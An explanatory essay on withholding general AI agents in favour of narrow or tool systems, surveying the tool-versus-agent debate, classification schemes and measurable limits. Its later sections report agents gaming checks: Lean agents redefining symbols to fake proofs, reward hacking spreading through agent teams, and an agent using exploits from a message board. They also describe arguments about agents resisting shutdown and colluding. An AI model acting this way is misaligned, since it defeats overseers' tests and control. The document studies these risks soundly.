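# Deploying only narrow or tool AI systems while withholding general agents

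## The strategy and where it came from

A leading AI developer or a state could decide to build and sell only AI systems that it has deliberately limited, and not to build general agents. A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction, across most kinds of cognitive work. For example, it could plan and run a research project or manage a company's accounts. The strategy allows only bounded systems, whose developers have limited their scope, ability to act or capability. These include narrow models, which are competent in a single domain such as protein structure, and non-agentic predictors, which may know about every subject but only answer questions and have no goals of their own. Much of the literature calls bounded systems "tool AI" when they inform or assist people while leaving the decisions to them.

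In the strict sense, withholding means not building general agents. A developer that builds them for internal use only, or releases them to selected users, follows a weaker policy, because someone can then steal, copy or misuse them.

The strategy rests on two claims. The sufficiency claim is that bounded systems provide most of what people want from AI, such as medicines, scientific results, cheaper services and defence against attack. The stability claim is that once bounded systems are available, no one has enough reason to build general agents. This claim is demanding because it must hold for every potential developer. The marginal gain from agents is the value of having general agents minus the value of the best bounded systems. If general agents would be worth 100 units to the world and bounded systems 90, most people would call the bounded systems sufficient, but the marginal gain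 would still be 10 units. A company or army that could collect most of that gain, or use it to beat a rival, might well have enough reason to build the agents. The sufficiency claim can therefore be true even if the stability claim is false. Laws and treaties could also prevent agents from being built when developers still have reason to build them, and several supporters of the strategy rely on such measures.

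### Models, agents and the software around them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) puts the count at billions or trillions and describes training as repeated small changes to the weights that improve a numerical score. The resulting model depends greatly on what the developer scores. In training by prediction, the model sees a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its score improves as it gives the true continuation more probability. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a model can pick up broad knowledge this way without being given any task to carry out in the world. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more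 frequent. If the reward comes only when a long task is finished, training favours whatever helps the system finish long tasks, including planning.

A predictor can also become an agent with no further training if it is run inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model in a loop. The scaffold prompts the model for the next command towards some goal, runs the command, feeds back the result and repeats. Whether a system acts therefore depends on both the model and the program around it, so selling only a predictor does not prevent customers from using it to build an agent.

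A human approval step is a point in a process where a person must check or authorise what the AI proposes. The short essay *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who reads both can reject the first. The example makes the approval step look more reliable than it is, because few bad plans are so obviously bad.

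The case for treating general agents as a separate danger is mostly about goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a goal can go wrong. Developers cannot list everything they would find unacceptable, so a capable agent may satisfy the wording of its goal in a harmful way. Training may also instil a goal that matches the intended one in every test but departs from it in use. In either case, an agent will usually do better at its goal if it keeps running and gains resources, so even one with a harmless assignment has reason to resist shutdown. Each kind of bounded system lacks something this danger depends on. A protein model makes no plans, a predictor (if it really has no goals) has no reason to resist shutdown, and a planner whose plans need approval cannot act alone. Misuse remains possible, because a person with bad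 aims can question a predictor too.

### Karnofsky, Tallinn and the Google Maps example

The distinction between tools and agents entered this debate through a charity evaluation. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, phoned the programmer Jaan Tallinn to discuss the Singularity Institute, a charity Tallinn supported that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up the call and the emails that followed. Karnofsky asked why a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions should not simply report the answer. In the emails Karnofsky compared such a system to Google Maps, which displays a route to the user's destination and leaves the user to follow it, change the constraints or ignore it. Karnofsky also sketched the program as a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores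 it and keeps the best, followed by a line that reports that action to the user.

Tallinn objected that the last line is easy to replace. Someone need only connect the system to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal, such as one that keeps querying the system for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Such a program would now be called a scaffold. Karnofsky at first answered that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but later granted that the extension was probably trivial. Developers now write such loops routinely, so Tallinn had the stronger argument on this point.

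They also discussed stability. Tallinn expected groups with competing systems to reduce the time those systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but thought it mattered little, since the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably win outright. Tallinn then asked whether people equipped with narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block general AI, for example through a world government, and guessed that the chance was "nontrivial but significantly below 50%". Karnofsky had come nearer to the stability claim in an earlier email. He argued that even a greedy or unethical owner would use such a system as an adviser, and that letting it loose to rewrite itself and act in the world would be "the last thing I'd want to do". This argument assumes that the owner fears losing control.

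A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the distinction in the form people still cite. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and some alternatives, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the two steps and choose which version of the second to write. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from an "oracle", which at the time meant a system with its own goals that people hold captive and question. A tool has no goals, so on this view there is no reason to expect it to deceive the person reading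 its output.

The essay argues that powerful tools are possible and much safer than agents, but not that a tool-only arrangement would last. Critics objected that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of other teams. Karnofsky replied that such people would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the Institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an instruction such as "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" conceals most of the difficulty. Karnofsky's loop runs through all possible actions, which no real planner can do. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can compute exactly what a given sequence of moves does, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at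 most 20. A system that beat human planners on open problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky held that such a system would look much like an agent on the inside, and that the people building it would need the same safety skills.

The reporting step creates a separate problem, because people may not understand the system's reasons. Suppose the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human can follow its explanation. If the designers then require answers people understand and believe, the system may select answers for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter: a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the system reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The problem is worst when the user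 can judge a plan only by reading it. A laboratory can make and test the protein without following the reasoning, which suggests that an approval step is about as reliable as the test used to check the plan.

In the discussion under the reply, Karnofsky tried to state the proposal precisely using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until the policies looked safe, implement them by other means, and automate more only once they had reason for confidence. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the first step, computing the policy. AIXI predicts its sensory input by summing over an enormous set of programs, and nobody knows what the representations inside those programs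 refer to. People can therefore have it optimise some feature of its own input, but not a state of the outside world, which is what they care about. Yudkowsky also doubted that a program could explain such an alien plan without working out which statements people would understand. It is still unsettled whether people can tell a powerful system what they want, and understand its plans, well enough for their approval to be a meaningful check.

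Another of Yudkowsky's points bears on whether the strategy is stable. Karnofsky had assumed that software naturally advises people, but Yudkowsky argued that most software acts without asking. Computers reallocate memory, cars change their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. Programmers remove humans wherever consulting them isn't worthwhile, and in his view they will do the same with AI tools as the tools improve.

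The following decade produced evidence for both sides. Language models trained by prediction turned out to be broadly knowledgeable systems that answer questions, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to a machine built around a goal. But companies then began turning these models into agents.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classified tools alongside three other types of AI system. In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next, a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims, and a tool is not designed to pursue goals at all. Bostrom doubted that ranking the types by safety was as easy as it looks, since each could more or less emulate the others, and thought that an explicitly agent-like structure might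 even make a very capable system more predictable. Grace added that checking in with a person once a day slows a system down very little, while a system that needs a person to understand every internal decision could be too slow to compete.

Drexler (2019) stated the stability claim most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general capability could come from a growing collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. The collection would be a composite system, in which several bounded systems and ordinary programs together do what none could do alone. Because such a collection could do everything customers wanted, Drexler concluded that "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across domains). But in the same section,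 Drexler expected that people would build AGI agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to realise the dream, and conceded that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Drexler's services also include task-bound agents, so the conclusion applies only to autonomous, self-modifying agents.

Aguirre, a physicist, turned the idea into a political programme. He argues with few reservations that tools are enough, since they can transform medicine, science and education, and people can get AGI's beneficial inventions without AGI. He sees the danger in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. On stability, his view is nearly the opposite of Drexler's. He describes companies and states racing towards AGI for money and power, and proposes to stop them with legal and hardware limits on computation, strict liability and regulation.

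Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They foresee three uses: helping human scientists, checking the proposed actions of agents and blocking dangerous ones, and helping researchers build still more capable AI safely. The second use assumes that somebody builds agents, so Scientist AI would keep some of its value even if the stability claim failed.

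### Abstaining for good or buying time

Few of these writers want to withhold general agents forever. Karnofsky valued tool mode partly as a way to work toward a safe agent through experiments. Aguirre is open to more powerful and independent systems once humanity has the science and institutions to build them safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

Waiting to build general agents is easier to sustain than never building them, which requires the extra gain from agents to remain unattractive or forbidden indefinitely. A leader that waits needs only enough time to learn how to build agents safely. Without an agreement, that time is limited to its lead in capability over its nearest rival. Suppose the lead is nine months and the safety research would take three years at the present pace. If the rival keeps its speed and builds an agent as soon as it can, bounded systems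 must make the research four times faster, or something must slow the rival down. Waiting alone is therefore unlikely to succeed when the lead is short and the safety problem is hard.

All of these proposals were made before general agents were an established product. The leading companies were turning towards general agents when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2025, and as of December 2026 they sell them. Karnofsky now works at one of these companies, Anthropic, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview. Dario Amodei, who was also on the 2011 call, runs Anthropic.

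A leader adopting the strategy today would therefore have to withdraw its existing agents or keep them and withhold stronger ones. Withdrawal is the stricter option, but it would send customers who have built their work around agents to the nearest competitor. Withholding only stronger agents would keep those customers but leave capable agents in use, and the leader would need a definition of "stronger" that still holds when someone puts a better scaffold around an existing model. Either way, the sufficiency claim is now harder to support because buyers can compare a bounded system with an agent they already use.

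## Deciding which systems to withhold

A leader that adopts the strategy needs a rule its engineers can apply to a particular product. The extremes are easy to classify, but most products developers sell fall between a protein-structure model and a program that runs a company on its own. Three published schemes draw the line in different places.

### Three schemes and six systems

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He opposes building any system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts the remaining systems by how many of the properties they have. He considers systems with only one the least troublesome. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy),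 a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligence). Systems with two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, instead use a five-level scale based on how much the model controls what a program does. In a "simple processor", the software displays the model's output and nothing else depends on it. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. In a "tool call", it picks a function and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next, though people still wrote the functions. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building this last kind when its code can go "beyond predefined constraints". They think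 systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

LawZero, the organisation developing Bengio's Scientist AI, divides agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason from it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one prevents most of the danger. Their example of goal-directedness is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. A classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities has no preference, but it gains one if its designers make one class count double. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and few affordances, in case one of these restrictions fails.

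The table applies the schemes to six systems. Aguirre classifies the bidding bot, and Bengio and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of a narrow agent. The other entries follow from the definitions and are open to argument.

| System | Overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Level of autonomy | Pillars of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Intelligence only: allowed | Simple processor: allowed | Narrow intelligence, no goals, few affordances: allowed |
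| Driverless car | Autonomy and intelligence, but narrow: allowed with strong controls | Multi-step agent: allowed | Goals and physical affordances, narrow intelligence: allowed if the risk is small |
| Bidding bot | Autonomy only: allowed | Multi-step agent: allowed | Goals, one affordance, little intelligence: allowed |
| Chat model without tools | Generality and intelligence: allowed with strong controls | Simple processor: allowed | Intelligence and probably some goals, few affordances: doubtful |
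| Coding agent built on a general model | All three: forbidden once it matches top people | Fully autonomous if it runs its own code freely: forbidden | All three: forbidden |
| Team of agents | Depends on the whole team and on who controls it | No level of its own | All three, with a risk of collusion: forbidden unless the members are narrow |

The schemes disagree most about chat models. A chat model is on the lowest level of autonomy, because what it writes does not affect how the program runs, yet it already has two of Aguirre's three properties. Whether it has goals is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues regard a model that has only learned to predict human text as free of goals, but developers usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it goal-directed. A leader that used only the levels of autonomy to decide which systems to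 withhold could make its chat model more capable for years without getting closer to the threshold for withholding it.

The levels of autonomy can be too strict for the coding agent. A weak model that writes a ten-line script and runs it freely is on the top level, although Aguirre would consider it autonomous but not very intelligent. The level also depends on how "predefined constraints" is interpreted. If the agent runs its code only on a sealed test machine, its developer can argue that it stays within them. Every scheme would allow the driverless car, but for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues would allow it because it is narrow. Narrowness is not a criterion in the levels of autonomy, which would allow the car because it cannot write its own code.

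The levels of autonomy are more practical for a leader drafting a rule, because an auditor can tell a system's level by reading its program. The pillars better explain why a system is dangerous, but goal-directedness is hard to establish. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that an observer can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal, even a rock, whose goal would be to roll downhill. To say that a chess program has a goal and a rock doesn't, the observer needs a further principle, such as whether describing a system in terms of goals helps explain what it does. Two auditors with different principles could disagree about the same model without either having made a mistake.

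### Limits that an auditor can measure

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. Aguirre proposes limits on both training compute and the computation used to run models. He argues that enforcing these limits through hardware is feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips.

A cap on training computation has the advantage of applying before a dangerous model exists, but it cannot separate agents from predictors, since either may take the same computation to train. Supporters of bounded systems therefore make conflicting proposals. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, so a low cap would hold back the system they offer as an alternative to agents. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. If better methods halve the computation needed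 for a given result every year, then after three years developers can achieve within the cap what would once have taken eight times the capped amount.

A leader can also limit what a system can do, for example by letting a model read documents and draft emails but leaving the sending to a person. Engineers can build such limits in ordinary software that people can inspect. For any system that acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, for instance that a person can always switch it off. Today such proofs work for short programs and simple properties. He hopes AI will extend them to the software around a model and eventually to models themselves.

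Classifying systems by their permitted actions is difficult because some permissions include others. A system that may run code can do nearly everything its computer can do. Even a system that only writes text can act through a person or program that does what the text says. Lists of forbidden actions are especially weak. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The grading software blocked four Lean commands. One agent found that it could still redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproven conjecture into a trivial truth without changing its wording. A list of allowed actions would have been safer, though such a list also rules out harmless actions that nobody thought to include.

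A third possible limit is the length of the tasks a system can complete. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures this as a time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time.

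An agent's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so a rule that limits the horizon would still allow agents that sometimes complete much longer tasks. Suppose that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon then has odds of 1 to 1 on eight-hour tasks, 4 to 1 (80%) on two-hour tasks, and 1 to 4 (20%) on 32-hour tasks. If ten attempts at a 32-hour task were independent, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. An eight-hour limit would therefore still let a customer get most of a week's work out of the system, if the customer can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

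*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, the best public model would pass a limit of 40 hours, one working week, in about two months.

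Single measurements are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An auditor enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have told whether the model exceeded it. In mid-January Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, and seven weeks later this already looked much too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more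 than four months of progress at the current pace.

Time horizons are also measured mainly on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers thought none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a long horizon in software does not imply that a system could run an organisation. A short horizon does not make a system harmless either, since some dangerous tasks, such as writing a convincing fraudulent letter, take little time.

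*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring the agency of systems built on large language models (LLMs) separately from their capability. Its measures are how rigidly a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking people, and whether it persists with a goal when its first approach fails. An auditor could test persistence by blocking the obvious route to a goal and recording what the system tries next. Measuring agency this way comes closer to Bengio and colleagues' concern than measuring task length does.

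None of these limits is enough by itself, but a leader can combine them. The leader can use training compute to decide which models to test, then use time horizons and tests of persistence to decide which of those are too capable to sell with tools. The leader can limit the rest to a list of permitted actions.

### Not building, internal use and selected users

A leader that withholds in the strict sense does not build a system that would exceed the limits. Even then, there is a risk that rivals will build their own general agents or that customers will convert allowed systems into agents.

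A weaker policy is to build general agents for internal use only. A developer could then use them to build stronger agents while the public saw only bounded products. Anthropic sells agents, so it does not follow this policy, but its research shows what a developer could keep for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own work, and Newsroom America gives the estimate as possibly a factor of two. Outsiders would find such internal use hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

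Agents can also misbehave while they are used only internally. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents found a shared message board and an OpenAI agent used exploits that other agents had suggested. Theft and misuse by staff remain possible too.

A developer can instead release an agent to selected users. Anthropic introduced its Mythos model this way in 2026, giving access to chosen organisations but not to the public. Careful selection reduces deliberate misuse but does less to control the model's own behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions an incident with Mythos that involved AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, which is presumably one of the more careful users. Each additional user also adds a place from which an account or a copy of the model can leak. If each of 50 organisations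 independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%.

### How an allowed system becomes an agent

Customers can put an allowed predictor in a scaffold and so build the agent that the leader withheld. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen to Scientist AI. Take a predictor that gives the probability of any answer to any question, and a customer who wants it to run an online shop. The customer writes a scaffold that works as follows:

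1. It sends the predictor a description of the shop and a list of possible next steps, and asks which of them an expert manager would take to raise profits.
2. It selects the step with the highest probability.
3. It turns that step into a command, such as a price change or an order for stock, and runs the command.
4. It adds the result to a file that records everything so far.
5. It sends the updated file to the predictor with the same question, and repeats.

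The predictor itself still has no goal. The customer's program states the goal in a sentence, and the shop's controls are the affordances. The file supplies the lasting memory that, according to Bengio and colleagues, a system needs to pursue a goal. A few lines of code have turned a simple processor into a multi-step agent without any further training, so a cap on training compute has no effect.

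How well the scaffold works depends on how reliable the predictor is. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. These figures are pessimistic because real agents can correct some mistakes, but a small improvement in an allowed predictor can still turn a useless scaffold into a useful agent without any change to the scaffold.

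Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers and block any whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This could stop a request for help with a bioweapon, but it would not stop the shop, because raising profits is legal and each step looks harmless. The leader would need to forbid a pattern of use, such as a program sending back long records at regular intervals with the same goal attached. The leader can look for that pattern while the model runs on its own computers, but not after publishing the weights. Aguirre also warns that users can probably remove any safety measures built into a published model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

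Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a different route in the short essay *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include money, energy, influence and the tool itself, which is intelligent and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, an excellent plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more intelligent the tool, the better the plan. This step might not be obvious to the people reading the plan. The plan could be a complicated one that turns the tool into an agent along the way, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

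Despite its title, the essay's argument does not require the tool to want anything, only a search through plans that counts the tool as an available resource. One commenter objected that people could tell a tool to make a million paperclips and stop, so a plan that created an agent that wanted endless paperclips would disobey the instruction. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. Another commenter wanted a technical account of when a tool becomes an agent before discussing how it might fail. The essay's defence was a toy example, with the admission that nobody yet knew how well it applied to real systems.

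The argument does not apply to a protein-structure model, which does not compare plans for the world. It is stronger for a general predictor that people ask for strategic advice. Designers could weaken the argument by having the predictor answer as if it did not exist, which Bengio and colleagues propose mainly to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. The predictor would then not count itself among the available resources, but it could still recommend that people build some other agent. So far, developers have decided without such advice that agents were the best use of their predictors. One reader of the essay foresaw people gradually making a tool more agent-like because "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

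### Many services in place of one agent

If a composite system can do the work of a general agent, the leader gives up little by withholding the agent. Drexler thought that a large enough collection of services could do all of that work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives a small example of how this might work, in which a client wants a financial report on a company. An orchestrator program has a second program search for news and company filings, a third extract revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth write and run code to analyse the trend. The orchestrator then combines the results. None of the four programs could produce the report alone. Businesses also have a financial reason to use such systems, because they will not pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough.

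Aguirre recommends composite systems, provided people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. Some parts may be too complex to understand, but none should be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable, and people would make the important decisions. He defines AGI as combining high generality, capability and autonomy, so only low autonomy separates such a system from AGI. The case for composite systems therefore depends on human approval steps, which take more labor as the system grows. If the parts hand work to one another 1,000 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take 50 hours a day, or the work of six or seven people. A business is likely to check only a sample instead, and the system becomes more autonomous as that sample shrinks.

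Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the same arrangement could produce AGI without anyone deciding to build it, which they call "patchwork AGI". Agents that individually fall short of general intelligence could reach it together by passing each task to whichever of them does it best. Common standards for communication between agents make such combinations easier. The change could come gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The system could also hire human experts for narrow jobs while choosing the objectives itself, and they would still call this patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

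Collusion is another danger. Bengio and colleagues expect that if two capable AIs can each achieve more of their goals by cooperating at people's expense, they will do so even if nobody programmed them to. Narrow agents could combine complementary skills, and copies of the same model are especially likely to cooperate because they share goals. The argument applies only to systems that have goals, so it counts against Drexler's services where these are task-bound agents, but not against a composite system of protein models, weather models and ordinary databases.

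*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether bad behaviour can spread through a group of agents. The 20,111 agents were all released general models. They solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass only by cheating, which meant writing code to produce the faulty answer against its instructions. It could also submit honest code and fail, or report the test. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

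Even without an example, 33% of agents cheated in the first round in teams whose record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have learned the method from the record, since every honest solution failed and the cheat was the only example that passed. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record,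 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

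The same model behaved very differently depending on what it could read. This matters for composite systems because a leader that tested each service separately would have recorded the 7% and missed the 94%. The result applies most clearly to systems made of general language models with narrow job descriptions. Vaid's agents could read a record, infer what the team tolerated and write new code to match. A protein-structure model can do none of this, so the experiments provide little evidence against composite systems made of truly narrow models.

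Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Something similar can happen without planting, as it did with the DeepMind agents. Their platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems. The cause is less clear for the OpenAI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged their cheating without causing it. A cautious designer would still let services exchange only numbers and fixed fields, and would prevent one service from seeing another's accepted work. The drawback is that agents would learn less from each other, and that learning is part of the reason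 for having a team.

### Signs that the line is moving

The most direct sign is a rise in what an allowed model can do when only the scaffold has changed. To detect it, the leader must test its products in the best scaffold customers could find, not just as sold. It also needs a margin for infrequent testing and measurement error. Suppose the limit is a 40-hour horizon and the leader tests every six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 3.17 between tests, and going by ErnestScribbler's figure, a measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3. The leader must then act when a product measures 40 / (3.17 × 2.3), or about 5.5 hours. With monthly tests, it could wait until about 14 hours. The best public models are already at 27 hours, so even this seemingly generous limit would rule out tools and scaffolds for models well behind them.

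Human approval steps can weaken even when the written procedure stays the same. If people have approved every plan for months, the system may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading the plans. The leader can check by inserting plans with known faults and counting how many the approvers catch. It should also track how long they spend on each plan, especially where delay is dangerous, as in war.

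For composite systems, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also suggest mapping which agents exchange work. A cluster that stays together and exchanges a lot of work could be the core of a patchwork AGI, even if each agent in it would pass a test on its own. A developer can map the services on its own computers, but it will not see links that customers build between its products and other companies' systems.

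The wording of the rule can also change, particularly when a looser definition would increase sales. A leader could guard against this by reclassifying a fixed set of example systems, such as the six in the table, at every revision. If an unchanged coding agent moves from forbidden to allowed, the revision has loosened the rule, and the leader should have to explain why.

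## Building narrow models that match general ones

A leader that withholds general agents needs other products to sell, and narrow models are the easiest of these to keep within limits. The usual examples of successful narrow models are scientific, such as those that predict protein structure and weather. In other fields, general models have mostly taken over. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that the most competent AI system in any domain was now a general one. The best models for mathematics, for example, could also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Most supposedly specialized models are general models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further on one field. Fine-tuning improves a model in that field but isn't designed to remove its other abilities, so the result may not be narrow.

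### Four ways to make a narrow model

The most direct way to build a narrow model is to train it from scratch on one domain. This requires plenty of examples from the domain and a score that separates good answers from bad ones, but no other model.

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. These probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. If the teacher gives a smudged digit a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 25% chance of being a 9, the student also learns that these two digits look alike. The developer needs a teacher that is already good at the task, as well as many examples to run through it.

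Pruning means deleting the parts of a trained network that matter least to the chosen domain. The developer switches off one neuron (a small unit of the network) at a time, measures how much the network's error on examples from the domain changes, and deletes the neurons with the smallest effect first. Testing every neuron this way takes too long in a large model, so developers estimate all the changes at once from the gradient, which describes how the error responds to a tiny change in each weight. They usually then train the pruned network on the domain to recover lost performance. Pruning and retraining require full access to the model's weights.

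The remaining method, unlearning, trains the network further to remove unwanted skills, whether or not this makes it smaller. It also requires access to the weights, plus a way to check that the skills are gone.

Distillation, pruning and unlearning all start from a general model. A leader that withholds general agents can still use these methods, because a general model need not be an agent. The leader could train a broad predictor, keep it on its own computers and sell only the narrow models derived from it. The predictor would still be worth stealing, since a thief would only need to add a scaffold to make it act. The leader could instead start from a model that someone else has published, as Michaud and colleagues did with Meta's Llama, but it would then rely on other developers to keep building the general models it refuses to build itself. And if the only model good enough to copy is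 an agent, the leader has to build that agent first, so its policy becomes one of internal use only rather than withholding.

### When narrow training fails

Training from scratch avoids these problems, but it does not always work. Michaud and colleagues at MIT showed this with a puzzle they call compositional multitask sparse parity. The input is a row of ones and zeros. Some digits are switches and the rest are data, and each switch has its own small set of data digits. The network has to determine whether the sets whose switches are on contain an odd or even number of ones in total. It also has to learn which data digits belong to which switch.

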